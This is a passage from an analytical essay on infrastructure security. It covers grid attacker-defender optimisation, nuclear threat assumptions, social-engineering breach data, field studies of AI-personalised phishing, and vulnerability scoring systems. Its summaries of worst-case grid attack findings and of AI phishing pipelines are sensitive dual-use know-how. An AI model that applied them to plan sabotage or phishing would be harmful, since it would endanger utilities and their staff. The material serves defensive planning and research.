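If the intruder brings a power tool that opens the door in 30 seconds instead of 90, the remaining times fall to 230 seconds at the fence and 210 at the door. No alarm then comes early enough, so the chance drops from 90% to zero. A cabinet that took another minute to open would restore it to 90%. These calculations don't depend on why the intruder came.

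A large site has too many routes to check by hand. *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006) shows how a computer can find the weakest one. The paper studies routes across the US border near Yuma, Arizona, using only the chances of detection. The chance of escaping detection on a whole route is the product of the chances of escaping it on each section. Logarithms turn that product into a sum, so finding the weakest route becomes a shortest-path problem, which route-planning software solves quickly.

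Without new security, an infiltrator taking the best route had a 4% chance of being detected. Adding checkpoints, patrols, sensors and a helicopter, all visible to the infiltrator, raised this to 7% or 11%, depending on the number of checkpoints. A hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks raised it to 60%. Brown and colleagues trusted the comparison more than the absolute figures, and expected infiltrators to learn about the hidden measures eventually. Still, by far the largest improvement came from exploiting an infiltrator's false beliefs. A searcher that doesn't model minds couldn't estimate the benefit of secrecy, although it could find the weakest route.

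### Who decides how strong the attacker is

The last example assumes that the attacker has a power tool. For US nuclear plants, the government decides what to assume about attackers in the *design basis threat*, the official statement of the attack that a plant must be able to defeat. The regulation, eCFR's *Purpose and scope*, describes well-trained attackers with automatic weapons, explosives, vehicles and help from an insider. They may come as one group or as several groups through different entrances. The regulation also covers vehicle bombs and cyberattacks.

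The public text does not give the number of attackers. The NRC keeps such details confidential and bases them partly on intelligence about real groups. So people study attackers' minds, and the program that solves the fault tree receives only the limit they pass on, as in the proposed design.

The limit still partly reflects motives, because the number of people who attack together depends on how many want the attack badly enough to join it. The regulation also describes the attackers' state of mind, calling them "willing to kill or be killed". That willingness affects the search too, because attackers who expect to die don't need a way out.

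These descriptions change when attackers do. In April 2003, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued new orders on the threat. A later NRC rule, *Design Basis Threat*, applied similar requirements generally. The attacks had not altered the plants, so at least part of the official description fails the change-of-attacker test. The NRC still reviews the description regularly and revises it when the threat changes.

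A small change in the limit can remove whole groups of attacks from the results. In the cooling example, lowering the limit from two components to one reduces the attacker's options from three to one and removes the pumps from the list. If the intelligence behind the lower figure were wrong, the plant might leave both pumps unguarded. Repeating the search with several limits would show which targets keep appearing.

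The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal from June, would replace many of its detailed physical security rules with performance standards. It would maintain protection against "credible threats", and the NRC estimates net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that plant owners could dramatically weaken their defences. The proposal was apparently still pending in late October, when gHale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* that a different rule was the first major reactor change completed under the same presidential order.

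Varnado and Whitehead call an act "credible" if an attacker is able to carry it out. If regulators used the word for acts that someone seems likely to attempt, they would bring motives into a step that has mostly excluded them.

### Finding the most damaging combination

Fault trees suit events that either happen or don't, such as a meltdown. An electricity grid usually fails only partly, with some customers losing power while others keep it, so the defender wants to know which combination of damaged parts would cause the greatest loss.

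The number of combinations to test grows very quickly with the number of components. A system with 100 components has 161,700 sets of three and about 75 million sets of five. A grid with 500 substations, where equipment switches power between lines and changes its voltage, has about 255 billion sets of five. Testing them all at a thousand sets a second would take about eight years.

*Attacker-defender optimisation* finds the worst combination without testing them all. Salmeron, Wood and Baldick (2004), in *Analysis of Electric Grid Security Under Terrorist Threat*, applied it to power grids. In the notation of Brown and colleagues, the problem is:

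**max over x in X of [ min over y in Y(x) of c · y ]**

Here *x* is an attack, written as a list with a 1 for each component the attacker disables and a 0 for each other component. *X* contains the attacks within the attacker's means, such as those on at most five components. *Y(x)* contains the ways the operators could run what is left of the grid, and *y* is one of them. The cost, *c · y*, includes the cost of generating electricity and a much larger penalty for failing to supply customers. The inner part of the formula finds the operators' cheapest response to a given attack, and the outer part finds the attack that makes that response most expensive.

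This calculation includes people's reactions, but only as the best response the equipment allows, so the program doesn't have to predict what the operators will think. It doesn't have to know an attacker's motive either. The formula assumes an attacker who does as much damage as possible. If the model of the grid is right, the result is an upper limit on the damage anyone with the same means could do, including a thief or a confused vandal.

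*Worst-Case Interdiction Analysis of Large-Scale Electric Power Grids* (Salmeron, Wood and Baldick, 2009), a later paper by the same researchers, explains how to rule out many attacks at once. Suppose an attack on power lines A and B would cut off 500 megawatts, and that line C carries 30 megawatts and line D carries 20 in the damaged grid. The method assumes that repairing a line never increases the loss, and that disabling another line adds at most the power it was carrying. An attack on C and D can then cut off no more than 500 + 30 + 20, or 550 megawatts. If the computer has already found a different attack that cuts off 560, it can discard every attack that uses only these four lines.

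Each attack the computer tests gives it another limit of this kind. It then tests the attack that looks most damaging under all the limits so far, and stops when no untested attack could be much worse than the worst one found. Salmeron and colleagues used this method on a model of a regional US grid with more than 5,000 junctions and 500 substations. In one case, the method found an attack within 1% of the worst possible in the model after 389 rounds, which took 57 minutes on a laptop.

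### Why the researchers avoided guessing at motives

Some analysts had adapted accident fault trees to terrorism by estimating how likely someone was to attack each component. In *Analyzing the Vulnerability of Critical Infrastructure to Attack and Planning Defenses* (2005), Brown, Carlyle and colleagues regarded the results as guesses. They argued that civilian planners, who lack military planners' long experience of judging what an enemy will do, should prepare for what is possible instead of what seems likely. Salmeron and colleagues added in 2009 that nobody can know an attacker's exact motive in advance, and that a wrong guess could cause planners to overlook a devastating attack.

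Brown and colleagues were equally wary of accident statistics. They concluded that a lone attacker with a powerful rifle could severely damage a whole grid by hitting very reliable components at a few important substations. Someone who set priorities by studying past breakdowns would rank those components low because they rarely fail.

Brown and colleagues' case for ignoring motives nevertheless draws on knowledge of real attackers. They cite a captured al Qaeda training manual that contains instructions to collect public information and lists "vital economic centers" among its targets. They use the manual to justify assuming that terrorists will do as much damage as they can and will know enough to plan it. That assumption is reasonable for al Qaeda but not for people who steal copper from substations.

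Planners also can't tell from the worst case where money would do the most good, because that depends on how often people try each attack. Salmeron and colleagues accept that a different method may suit planners who know an attacker's motives for certain. Planners rarely have that certainty, but even knowing roughly how often thieves strike could help with the less serious losses.

### What the searches found

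The first tests used a standard model grid that supplies 2,850 megawatts. Salmeron and colleagues assumed that one person could disable an overhead line, two a transformer and three a substation. They found an attack by six people on six lines that would cut off 1,373 megawatts, or 48% of the supply. Another attack, on a substation and three lines, would cut off 1,258 megawatts, but the damage would last longer because they assumed that repairs would take three days for a line and 32 days for a transformer or large substation.

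Measured by the total energy customers would lose before repairs were complete, the worst attack found would cause a loss of 557,712 megawatt-hours. It struck the large substation, a transformer in another substation and one line. If the grid's owners made both substations invulnerable, the worst attack found would cause a loss of 272,160 megawatt-hours, or 51% less. These early searches used an approximate method, so they may have missed worse attacks.

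The choice of what to measure mattered even more on the regional grid. The attack with the largest immediate power loss struck six lines, three junctions and one substation. It cut off nearly 8,400 megawatts, about 12% of peak demand, and customers went without 232 gigawatt-hours before repairs were complete. With the same resources, an attack on five substations cut off less power at first but left customers without 1,095 gigawatt-hours, almost five times as much. Salmeron and colleagues describe this as a difference in the attacker's intent. In the proposed design, the owners would choose the measure when they stated their losses, by saying whether a short, wide blackout is worse than a long one.

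Brown and colleagues then looked for the best defence of a 48-junction test grid against an attack on four lines. Without any defence, the worst attack cost $915,023 an hour. Protecting the best choice of eight lines reduced that to $421,028, but only two of the eight were among the four lines in the original worst attack. Protecting all four of those lines, plus the best choice of four others, reduced the cost only to $538,192, almost 28% higher.

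That result is a problem for the third step of the proposed design, which produces a ranked list. Working down such a list is sound only if the best eight things to protect include the best four, and in a network they may not. Brown and colleagues compare this to a town choosing where to keep its bomb-disposal trucks. A single truck belongs in the centre, but the best places for two may both be elsewhere.

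The same approach works for other networks. Military officers studying with Brown and colleagues modelled part of the US emergency oil reserve in Louisiana, using only public information. Destroying the two storage sites would stop all the oil. If the government protected a "backbone" of critical components, an attacker would have to destroy at least seven other components to cut the maximum output by more than half.

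### Nine substations and the missing physics

The best-known finding of this kind comes from a study by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates electricity transmission between US states. According to a March 2014 report in the *Wall Street Journal*, the study found that losing nine of the country's 55,000 substations on a busy summer day could cause a coast-to-coast blackout. The study is not public, so outsiders can't examine its assumptions.

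The results from the regional grid neither confirm nor refute that finding. A national blackout would require a *cascade*, in which the first failures overload other equipment until it shuts down too. Salmeron and colleagues left cascades out of their model, reasoning that operators can recover from one within hours or days, as far as the damage allows, whereas replacing transformers may take weeks or months. That is sensible for estimating economic losses, but the National Academies' *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012) warns that a long, widespread blackout could kill many people in some circumstances, such as a heat wave. An owner who gives great weight to those deaths would need a model that includes cascades.

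Other simplifications can make an attack look more or less effective than it is. The models' simplified equations leave out voltage collapse. The 2004 study also assumes that the grid's computer controls are already secure, which excludes any attack that combines hacking with physical damage. The regional grid data did not show which transformers belonged to which substation, so Salmeron and colleagues had to infer this.

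Even the assumption that repairs always help can be false. Suppose two power lines connect the same two places and current divides equally between them, but one can carry 100 megawatts and the other only 10. With both in service, the total can't exceed 20 megawatts, because each line takes half and the small one would overload. An attacker who cut the small line would improve the supply, because the large line could then carry its full 100 megawatts. Salmeron and colleagues give this example themselves, and say that in thousands of rounds on their test grids they never found a case that broke their limits.

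US grid rules combine this kind of search with knowledge of attackers. Under the CIP-014 standard, companies first identify the substations whose loss could make the grid unstable or start cascading failures. They then assess the threats to those substations, considering past attacks on similar sites and warnings from intelligence agencies. The first stage would suit an AI that does not model minds, but the second explicitly considers attackers.

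### What AI could add

Unlike the best bug finders, the programs that solve fault trees and optimise attacks on grids contain no knowledge of people beyond what their users supply. A utility can therefore search its physical systems with the strongest established tools without using software that models minds.

AI could probably help most with building the models. Varnado and Whitehead expect mechanical, electrical and control engineers to work out every place from which someone could disable each piece of equipment. A language model might extract much of this from drawings and maintenance records, and detect, for example, that both pumps' cables run through the same corridor. There seems to be no published test of how well an AI does this for a whole site, or whether it finds physical attacks that the older methods miss.

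Such a test would also need a way to recognise a correct answer. A simulator can confirm that an attack would stop the cooling in the model, but not that the model matches the plant. The utility could check parts of the model during planned maintenance by switching off one pump and seeing whether the other takes over as the diagram predicts. It couldn't safely check the most important combinations this way, because they would cause the disaster.

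## Attacks that work through people

A search of the water utility's code and pumps can miss attacks that don't break either one. If a caller persuades the help desk to reset an engineer's password, the login system works as designed and lets the caller in. The most familiar such attack is *phishing*, a message that tricks someone into revealing a password, opening a harmful file or following a link. In *pretexting*, the attacker uses an invented story to deceive the victim in a live conversation, often by phone. An attacker can also buy access that someone else has stolen. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a yearly study of security incidents by the telecommunications company Verizon, puts the typical price at about $700 for an ordinary account and $1,300 for an administrator's.

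Insiders already have access and may misuse it because they are bribed or threatened. Other attackers use functions that the organisation permits. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a yearly report from Google's incident investigators, describes callers who persuaded employees to authorise the attackers' version of a legitimate business application, which gave the attackers access to the company's data. Verizon describes attackers who flood an employee's inbox with spam, then pose as the help desk on Microsoft Teams and offer to fix it. The employee shares control of the computer through an approved tool, so a search for malicious code would find nothing.

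### How often attackers start with a person

Verizon's figures cover more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from November 2024 to October 2025, and almost a hundred organisations contributed data. Mandiant's figures come from its own investigations in 2025.

| How the attacker first got in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited software weakness | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing | 16% | 6% (email only) |
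| Live impersonation | 6% | 11% (voice only) |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Insiders | Left out | 6% |

The routes through people add up to about 35% in Verizon's data and 32% in Mandiant's, so they are roughly as common as software exploits. The rest includes infected websites, break-ins through suppliers and routes that fit no category.

These totals are approximate because one attack can belong in several rows. If a phishing email yields a password and the thief uses it a month later, the breach could count as phishing or as stolen credentials. Verizon classifies each breach by the first action it can identify, and leaves employees' mistakes and deliberate misuse out of this calculation. The share for stolen credentials would have been 16% had Verizon not started counting pretexting separately this year. Credential abuse appears at some stage in 39% of breaches.

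Mandiant assigns each case a single route of entry and counts only cases where it could identify one. It typically records "stolen credentials" when the first sign of trouble was a login with a valid password, so some of these cases may have begun with a phishing email. In another 10% of cases, a different group had already broken in, and the figures don't show how.

Verizon also reports a "human element" in 62% of breaches, a much broader figure that includes honest mistakes. It excludes malicious insiders, as SANS's *Tackling Modern Human Risks in Cybersecurity* (2024) explained when Verizon changed the definition. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of attacks that start with a deceived or disloyal employee.

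The balance also depends on what the organisation runs. SecurityWeek reports that voice phishing accounted for 23% of the cloud service intrusions Mandiant investigated, and software exploits for only 6%. A utility that keeps its billing records in a cloud service would learn little about its most likely break-ins by searching for software flaws.

### People as components

An AI that does not model minds can include people in its search for attacks without predicting what they will do. It treats each person as a component that may do anything their access allows, and looks for harm that could follow. It needs only a table of who can do what, such as change a chlorine setting, open the pump room or reset a password.

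Suppose the utility's payment system requires one step to create a payment and another to approve it:

**theft = someone creates a false payment AND someone approves it**

A clerk can do both, a manager can only approve, and an IT administrator can reset anyone's password and then log in as that person. The search looks for the smallest groups of people who could steal the money, as a fault tree identifies the smallest combinations of failures that would stop a reactor's cooling.

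| Rule | Smallest groups who could steal |
|---|---|
| The clerk may create and approve | Clerk; administrator |
| Nobody may approve a payment they created | Clerk and manager; administrator |
| As above, and the security officer must confirm any reset of the manager's password | Clerk and manager; administrator and manager; administrator and security officer |

The two-person rule in the second row, which accountants call *separation of duties*, removes the clerk's path. But the administrator can still reset both passwords and act as both people, so the rule doesn't fully work until someone else has to confirm the reset. This weakness is realistic, since Mandiant reports that a criminal group it calls UNC3944 has impersonated employees when asking help desks for new passwords and changes to login settings.

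The same finding applies whether a clerk takes a bribe, gives in to blackmail or has their password stolen. It also passes the change-of-attacker test, since the groups in the table change only when the permissions do. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, similarly recommends that organisations defending against personalised phishing assume some accounts will eventually be compromised and limit the damage.

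However, counting people assumes that everyone outside the group does their job. If the manager approves whatever the clerk submits, the clerk can steal alone again, even if the manager is honest. The rule needs to give the manager something independent to check, such as a delivery record that the clerk can't edit. The searcher can verify that the record exists and that the clerk has no access to it, but it can't predict whether a busy manager will read it, because it doesn't model minds.

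### Defences that still work when someone is fooled

A phishing-resistant login key protects an account even if its owner fully believes the attacker's story. The key is a small device, or a chip in a phone or laptop, that stores a separate secret for each website. At login, the site sends a random number, the browser sends the key the site's actual address, and the key signs the number with the secret for that address. A fake site has a different address, so the key cannot give it a valid signature. A code sent by text message lacks this protection because the victim can type it into the fake site, which passes it to the real one within seconds.

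*How effective is basic account hygiene at preventing hijacking* (2019), by Kurt Thomas and Angelika Moscicki of Google, reports that text-message codes stopped 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones. Prompts on the user's phone stopped 99% of bulk attacks and 90% of targeted ones. None of the users who relied only on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the study. People who choose to use keys may also be more careful than others, which could explain part of this result, but the way keys work is a good reason to expect a large effect.

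Keys protect only the login. They would not have stopped the employees from authorising the attackers' application or sharing their screens with a fake help desk. A caller can also get around an existing key by persuading the real help desk to register a new one. Keys also have to be in use, and in one set of data Verizon examined, 37% of organisations had at least one cloud administrator's account with multi-factor login (a second proof of identity besides the password) switched off.

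Measured effects are much harder to find for separation of duties. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) recommend *least privilege*, a related control that gives each account only the access its owner needs. They also recommend dividing networks so that an intruder can't move freely, but their experiment tested neither control. The payment example shows that a two-person rule removes an attack path in principle, but not how much money such rules save in practice, where colleagues may share passwords or approve payments without checking them.

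### The cost of suspecting everyone

If the worst-case assumption is applied strictly, nearly every workplace counts as insecure. A lone operator on the night shift can overdose the water with treatment chemicals, an engineer can damage a pump, and a driver can crash a tanker. If the search also includes pairs of people working together, a utility with 200 employees has 19,900 pairs, and some of them could get around almost any two-person rule.

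Most of these people will never deliberately misuse their access. Deliberate misuse by insiders made up just under 4% of breaches in Verizon's data, and the motive in 60% of those was convenience, such as emailing files home to keep working. Mandiant's figure is higher, at 6%, but most of those cases involved North Korean IT workers. The worst-case assumption is therefore far too pessimistic about employees' honesty. It is more reasonable for their accounts, because a thief who has an employee's password can use the account without the employee's cooperation.

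Precautions that guard against everyone can themselves cause harm. If two operators had to approve an emergency shutdown of the chlorine pumps, a delay in reaching the second could poison customers. The utility could instead let anyone stop the pumps but require two people to approve raising the dose above a set level, or fit a pump that physically can't deliver a dangerous amount. For payments, it could let one person handle sums under $1,000. The searcher would soon report that a clerk could send fifty payments of $999, so the limit must also apply to the daily total.

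Keeping permissions small also takes a lot of work. Verizon describes making informed decisions about least privilege in cloud systems as "an almost impossible task" under normal time pressure. Half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions in suppliers' cloud systems were still open after almost eight months.

The utility can reduce the burden by labelling each finding with the fewest people needed to exploit it and the loss that would result. A path that lets one account poison the water deserves a strict control, while one that needs three people to steal a laptop probably doesn't. This ranking uses no information about motives, so it treats a contented employee and one under threat of blackmail alike, whereas a system that models attackers might not. One of Verizon's contributors, with software on almost 270,000 work computers, found that about 1 in 500 employees had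 used a work device to view material that could expose them to coercion. Supervising those people more closely might prevent some attacks, but it would considerably reduce their privacy.

### What an attacker gains by modelling people

A permissions table shows that an attacker could use the manager's account to authorize a theft, but not what kind of email would get the manager to click. Recent experiments with AI-written phishing show how much that knowledge helps an attacker.

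Czybik and colleagues ran the largest field test of phishing personalised by AI, sending emails to staff at a German university with 7,741 employees. Their software searched the web for each address, used AI models to write a profile of the person, chose a plausible sender and composed a message. Staff clicked on about 4% of generic emails, 10.0% of those personalised by AI and 24.2% of those a phishing researcher had personalised by hand. The researcher spent seven minutes on each message, while the AI took about 45 seconds and cost less than three cents.

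The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of personalisation. Everyone who received a personalised email had information about them online, while most recipients of generic emails did not. Among those who did, generic emails got click rates of 3.3% to 7.6%, depending on the group. Those groups had only about 100 people each, but their results suggest that AI personalisation may have raised click rates by less than the apparent near-tripling. On the other hand, the university had warned everyone that a phishing exercise was coming, and the AI models were small enough to run on a single graphics card. Both probably kept click rates down.

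*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) found no gap between AI and human experts. Among 101 participants, 12% clicked on ordinary phishing emails, 54% on emails from human experts, 54% on fully automated ones and 56% on AI emails that a person had helped with. These rates are a poor guide to an ordinary office because the participants had signed up to receive what they believed was targeted marketing and had told the researchers where they worked or studied. The four groups were also small. The similarity between the AI and expert results is more informative than the rates themselves, and the AI models used were released in 2024.

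More detail about the target doesn't always help the attacker. Czybik and colleagues found that people with the most information online clicked least, apparently because the AI paraphrased long profiles into vaguer messages. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working adults to judge emails that they knew were simulated phishing. The emails had four levels of detail, from the name of the workplace up to a coworker and a shared project. Each extra level raised the odds that someone said they would click by 28%, which roughly doubled the odds from the lowest level to the highest. But details that were wrong, vague or unlike the workplace's usual communication made people suspicious. A searcher that doesn't model people could list the public details about the manager, but could not judge which of them would be believable.

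None of this has clearly shown up in the breach figures yet. Phishing made up 44% of the break-in methods that 793 malicious users sought help with from Anthropic's AI, according to Verizon, but its share of breaches has barely changed in several years. Verizon's data end in October 2025 and exclude fraud against private individuals, where AI may have helped criminals more.

How much a better lure matters also depends on whom the attacker has to fool. The table below applies the click rates from the German university to the water utility, on the simplifying assumption that people click independently of one another:

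| Type of email | At least one of 50 employees clicks | The manager clicks | Both the clerk and the manager click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 87% | 4% | 0.16% |
| AI-personalised | 99.5% | 10% | 1% |
| Human-personalised | Over 99.9% | 24% | 6% |

A click does not always lead to a break-in, and colleagues may warn each other or fall for the same story. Still, an attacker who can use any account hardly needs to understand anyone, because even a generic email will probably fool somebody. In that case, the mind-blind assumption that some account will be compromised is close to the truth. The two-person rule makes the theft much harder for every attacker, but it also increases a skilled attacker's advantage over a less skilled one. AI personalisation makes a click by the manager two and a half times as likely, and clicks by both people more than six times as likely.

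## Whether ranking the findings brings attacker models back

Suppose that searches of the water utility's software, pumps and staff permissions produce four findings. Each leads to one of the assets that the managers rated earlier, and the utility can afford to fix two. The chances are invented:

| Finding leads to | Loss | Chance it works if tried | Loss × chance it works | Chance someone tries in a year | Expected yearly loss |
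|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment control | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Pumping | 80 | 0.5 | 40 | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| Billing | 30 | 0.9 | 27 | 0.40 | 10.8 |
| Staff mail | 20 | 0.9 | 18 | 0.30 | 5.4 |

A ranking that leaves attackers out can use only the loss an attack would cause and the chance that it would work if tried. That ranking puts treatment control and pumping first, and fixing them removes 1.3 of the 17.5 units of expected yearly loss. A ranking that includes the chance of an attempt puts billing and staff mail first, and fixing those removes 16.2 units, about twelve times as much.

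Fixing billing and mail leaves treatment control open, though, so the worst remaining finding scores 50 per attempt, compared with 27 if the utility had fixed treatment control and pumping instead. Attackers who find billing closed may move to whatever is still open. The estimates of attempts could also be wrong. If the yearly chance of an attempt on treatment control were 11% instead of 1%, the utility should fix it before staff mail. Few utilities have enough experience of sabotage to rule out an error of that size.

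Dropping the attempt column doesn't make the ranking neutral. It gives the same order as assigning every finding the same chance of an attempt, and that order also makes the worst remaining loss per attempt as small as possible. The utility is therefore choosing either to treat attempts as equally likely or to plan for the worst case. Treating them as equally likely is a claim about attackers, and in this example it is badly wrong. A record of past attempts can't show that planning for the worst case is mistaken, because that is a decision about which losses the utility refuses to risk.

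### Testing the standard inputs

Most organisations rank software flaws with published scores, so it matters how much those scores depend on attackers' aims. The change-of-attacker test can show this, as long as only the attackers' aims change and not their abilities. For a record of past attacks, the test is whether the record would have been different if the attackers had always wanted something else.

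The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. FIRST, a non-profit that supports security response teams, maintains it. CERT/CC's *EPSS → SSVC Intro* describes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) as a "daily estimate" of the probability that exploitation activity will appear within 30 days. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue.

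Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) comes from Carnegie Mellon University, the home of CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of software flaws. An analyst answers a few questions, called decision points, and follows a decision tree to an instruction instead of a number. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* describes different trees for software suppliers, organisations that deploy software and coordinators who handle reports of flaws. CISA has its own tree.

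| Input | What it records | Would different aims change it? |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS attack vector | How close an attacker must get, from anywhere on the internet to touching the machine | No |
| CVSS attack complexity | Whether the attacker must defeat a built-in defence or obtain a secret for each target | No |
| CVSS attack requirements | Whether the attack needs special conditions, such as lucky timing | No |
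| CVSS privileges required | What kind of account the attacker needs beforehand | No |
| CVSS user interaction | Whether another person has to do something | No, but it describes the victim's behaviour |
| CVSS impact (six metrics) | Loss of secrecy, accuracy and service, in the flawed system and in others | No |
| CVSS exploit maturity (optional) | Whether attacks or attack code have appeared | Yes |
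| CVSS security requirements (optional) | How much the owner depends on secrecy, accuracy and service | No, if the owner rates only the loss |
| EPSS | Chance of exploitation activity within 30 days | Yes |
| KEV | Whether attackers have exploited the flaw | Yes |
| SSVC exploitation | No evidence, a public demonstration, or active attacks | Yes for active attacks, much less for a demonstration |
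| SSVC technical impact | Partial or total control of the flawed software | No |
| SSVC automatable | Whether a program can reliably do everything from finding targets to exploiting them | No |
| SSVC system exposure | How easily someone on the internet can reach the system | No |
| SSVC value density | How much an attacker gains from each success | Partly |
| SSVC utility | Automatable and value density combined | Partly |
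| SSVC safety impact, public safety impact, public well-being impact | Harm to people, the environment and finances | No |
| SSVC mission impact, mission prevalence | Damage to, or importance for, essential work | No |
| SSVC human impact | Safety and mission impact combined | No |
| SSVC mitigation status (CISA only) | Whether a fix exists and how disruptive it is | No |
| SSVC coordinators' other questions | Whether a report is public and credible, how many suppliers it concerns, how they respond, and whether publication would help | No |

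The CVSS base metrics, which make up the first six rows, do well because they describe what an attacker must be able to do. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), analysts should assume that the attacker knows the flaw perfectly and has advanced knowledge of the target, so they don't have to estimate anyone's skill. FIRST gives a higher severity to flaws that people can exploit over a network because it assumes these have more potential attackers, but that assumption is about how many people could attack, regardless of their motives.

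User interaction is the most psychological of the base metrics. Analysts choose "passive" if the victim only has to do something ordinary, such as viewing a page that contains malicious content, and "active" if the victim has to take a specific, conscious step, such as dismissing a security warning. The rating is the same whether a thief or a poisoner wrote the page, but it still refers to the victim's mind. An input can therefore pass the change-of-attacker test and still involve psychology. A mind-blind searcher could probably record that an attack needs someone to dismiss a warning, but it would break the rule against modeling minds if it predicted that the night operator will dismiss it.

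A base score published alone also contains an assumption about attack attempts. If nobody supplies the exploit maturity, FIRST's standard assumes the worst case, that the flaw is already under attack. In its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), FIRST warns that the base score measures severity, not risk, and strongly recommends that organisations add threat information.

### Motives inside a forecast

EPSS does not describe attackers' motives, but its scores can depend heavily on them. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) compares scoring systems on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers disrupted in December 2015, cutting power to up to 225,000 customers. The paper reports very low EPSS scores for substation equipment and attributes them to the fact that criminals can hardly make money from attacking it, but does not test this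 explanation. If the explanation is right, a utility that uses EPSS to judge the risk of sabotage is relying on a forecast shaped mainly by the behavior of criminals seeking money.

Hellsten and colleagues also convert the 30-day forecast, *p*, into a yearly one, on the naive assumption that the score stays constant:

**yearly chance = 1 − (1 − p)^(365/30)**

A score of 3% becomes about 31%. The utility can't put that figure directly in the attempt column of its table, because EPSS estimates the chance that someone exploits a flaw anywhere, and the utility needs the chance that someone attacks its own copy.

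A more basic difficulty is that EPSS makes predictions only for flaws in the public CVE list, as CERT/CC notes, and KEV lists flaws by the same identifiers. A weakness the searcher has just found in the utility's own billing code has no CVE entry, and neither does a badly placed pump or an administrator with too many permissions. For much of the list this design would produce, there would be no attack statistic to leave out, and someone would have to estimate the chance of an attempt from comparable cases.

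### How much depends on one question

In the tree published by CISA (2022), an SSVC ranking appears to depend on attackers more than one would expect from its decision points, nearly all of which pass the test. The tree combines the answers on exploitation, automation, technical impact, and mission and well-being into one of four decisions: Track, Track*, Attend and Act. CISA recommends normal update schedules for the two Track outcomes, faster repair for Attend, and repair as soon as possible for Act.

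The answers other than exploitation can combine in twelve ways. Changing exploitation from "none" to "active" makes the decision more urgent in nine of them. A flaw can reach Act only if it is being actively exploited.

Suppose a flaw at the water utility gives total control of the treatment system, but a program can't exploit it automatically and nobody has attacked it yet. The tree returns Track*, so the flaw waits for the normal update. A billing flaw of medium importance also gives total control, but programs can exploit it automatically and criminals are already using it, so the tree returns Act. The billing flaw comes first, as it does in the expected-loss ranking, and the tree has the same weakness if a saboteur appears.

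A utility that wanted to rank flaws without modeling attackers could answer "active" to the exploitation question for every flaw, as CVSS does by default. The tree would still usefully divide the twelve combinations of other answers into three Track, five Attend and four Act. Answering "none" throughout would separate the flaws less well, with nine Track, one Track* and two Attend. Computers can supply most of the other answers. Hellsten and colleagues derived technical impact and automation from CVSS metrics, and mission and well-being from each machine's position in the network. Only the exploitation answer came from a catalogue of attacks.

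Two features of CISA's guide still allow beliefs about attackers to affect the ranking. Its decision tree has no "unknown" option, and when information is missing, CISA makes the most reasonable assumption based on earlier events. An analyst who doesn't know whether a flaw is automatable may therefore rely on what happened to similar flaws. The guide also describes the combination of mission and well-being as a way to determine whether exploitation is *likely*, although both measure importance. This assumes that attackers are most likely to target whatever matters most to the owner, an assumption that fits saboteurs better than thieves.

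### Indirect routes

Value density is an apparently technical rating that can depend on an attacker's motive. Analysts usually call a system's value "concentrated" if professional operators look after it, as they do a database, and "diffuse" if ordinary users do. CERT/CC's *Value Density* makes an exception for encrypted messaging apps, whose value may be concentrated because their messages are uniquely valuable to law enforcement. Unlike the usual rule, this exception depends on who wants the data. CERT/CC also suggests that analysts can use value density in place of mission impact when value density is easier to judge. At the water utility, this would replace the managers' rating of 30 for billing with an estimate of what a thief could gain from it.

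People assign severity labels, so similar influences can affect them. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Patchstack as of 04/02/2026* (2026) compares NIST's ratings with those of Patchstack, a security company. Of 320 values for 40 flaws, 228 (71.3%) matched. For one flaw, Patchstack recorded no loss of confidentiality and NIST recorded a high loss, explaining that the description mentioned nothing to limit it. The two disagreed about how to treat missing information, which isn't evidence that either was thinking about attackers' aims.

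Thinking about attackers could still affect a label. FIRST tells analysts to rate a "reasonable, final outcome" that an attacker can achieve. An analyst who has spent the week on data theft may consider only the stolen records and overlook what a saboteur could do with the same access. An AI trained on thousands of these labels would learn to make the same omission. No published study seems to have measured how much of the disagreement between raters comes from their different ideas about attackers.

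Sometimes a score that looks technical is based entirely on the attack record. Lockheed Martin's IronMiner rates flaws from 1 to 10. In a sample of 113 flaws examined by Hellsten and colleagues, IronMiner and CVSS version 3 both averaged 7.55. But Lockheed Martin fitted IronMiner to predict which flaws appear in KEV, using 26 features, only four of which came from the main US vulnerability database. A reader couldn't tell from the averages alone that IronMiner's scores would change with attackers' aims.

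Prices can also bring attacker models back indirectly. CERT/CC's *Utility* suggests that an exploit's market price could measure its usefulness to an adversary, and gives the example of Zerodium, a firm that published what it would pay. CERT/CC presumes that prices depend partly on how many exploits are already for sale and on which software the customers' targets use. A price therefore fails the change-of-attacker test. A bug bounty, the reward a company pays outsiders who report flaws, can be safer if the company bases it on its own losses. But if the company has to outbid exploit buyers, its bounties will follow their prices and reflect what attackers want.

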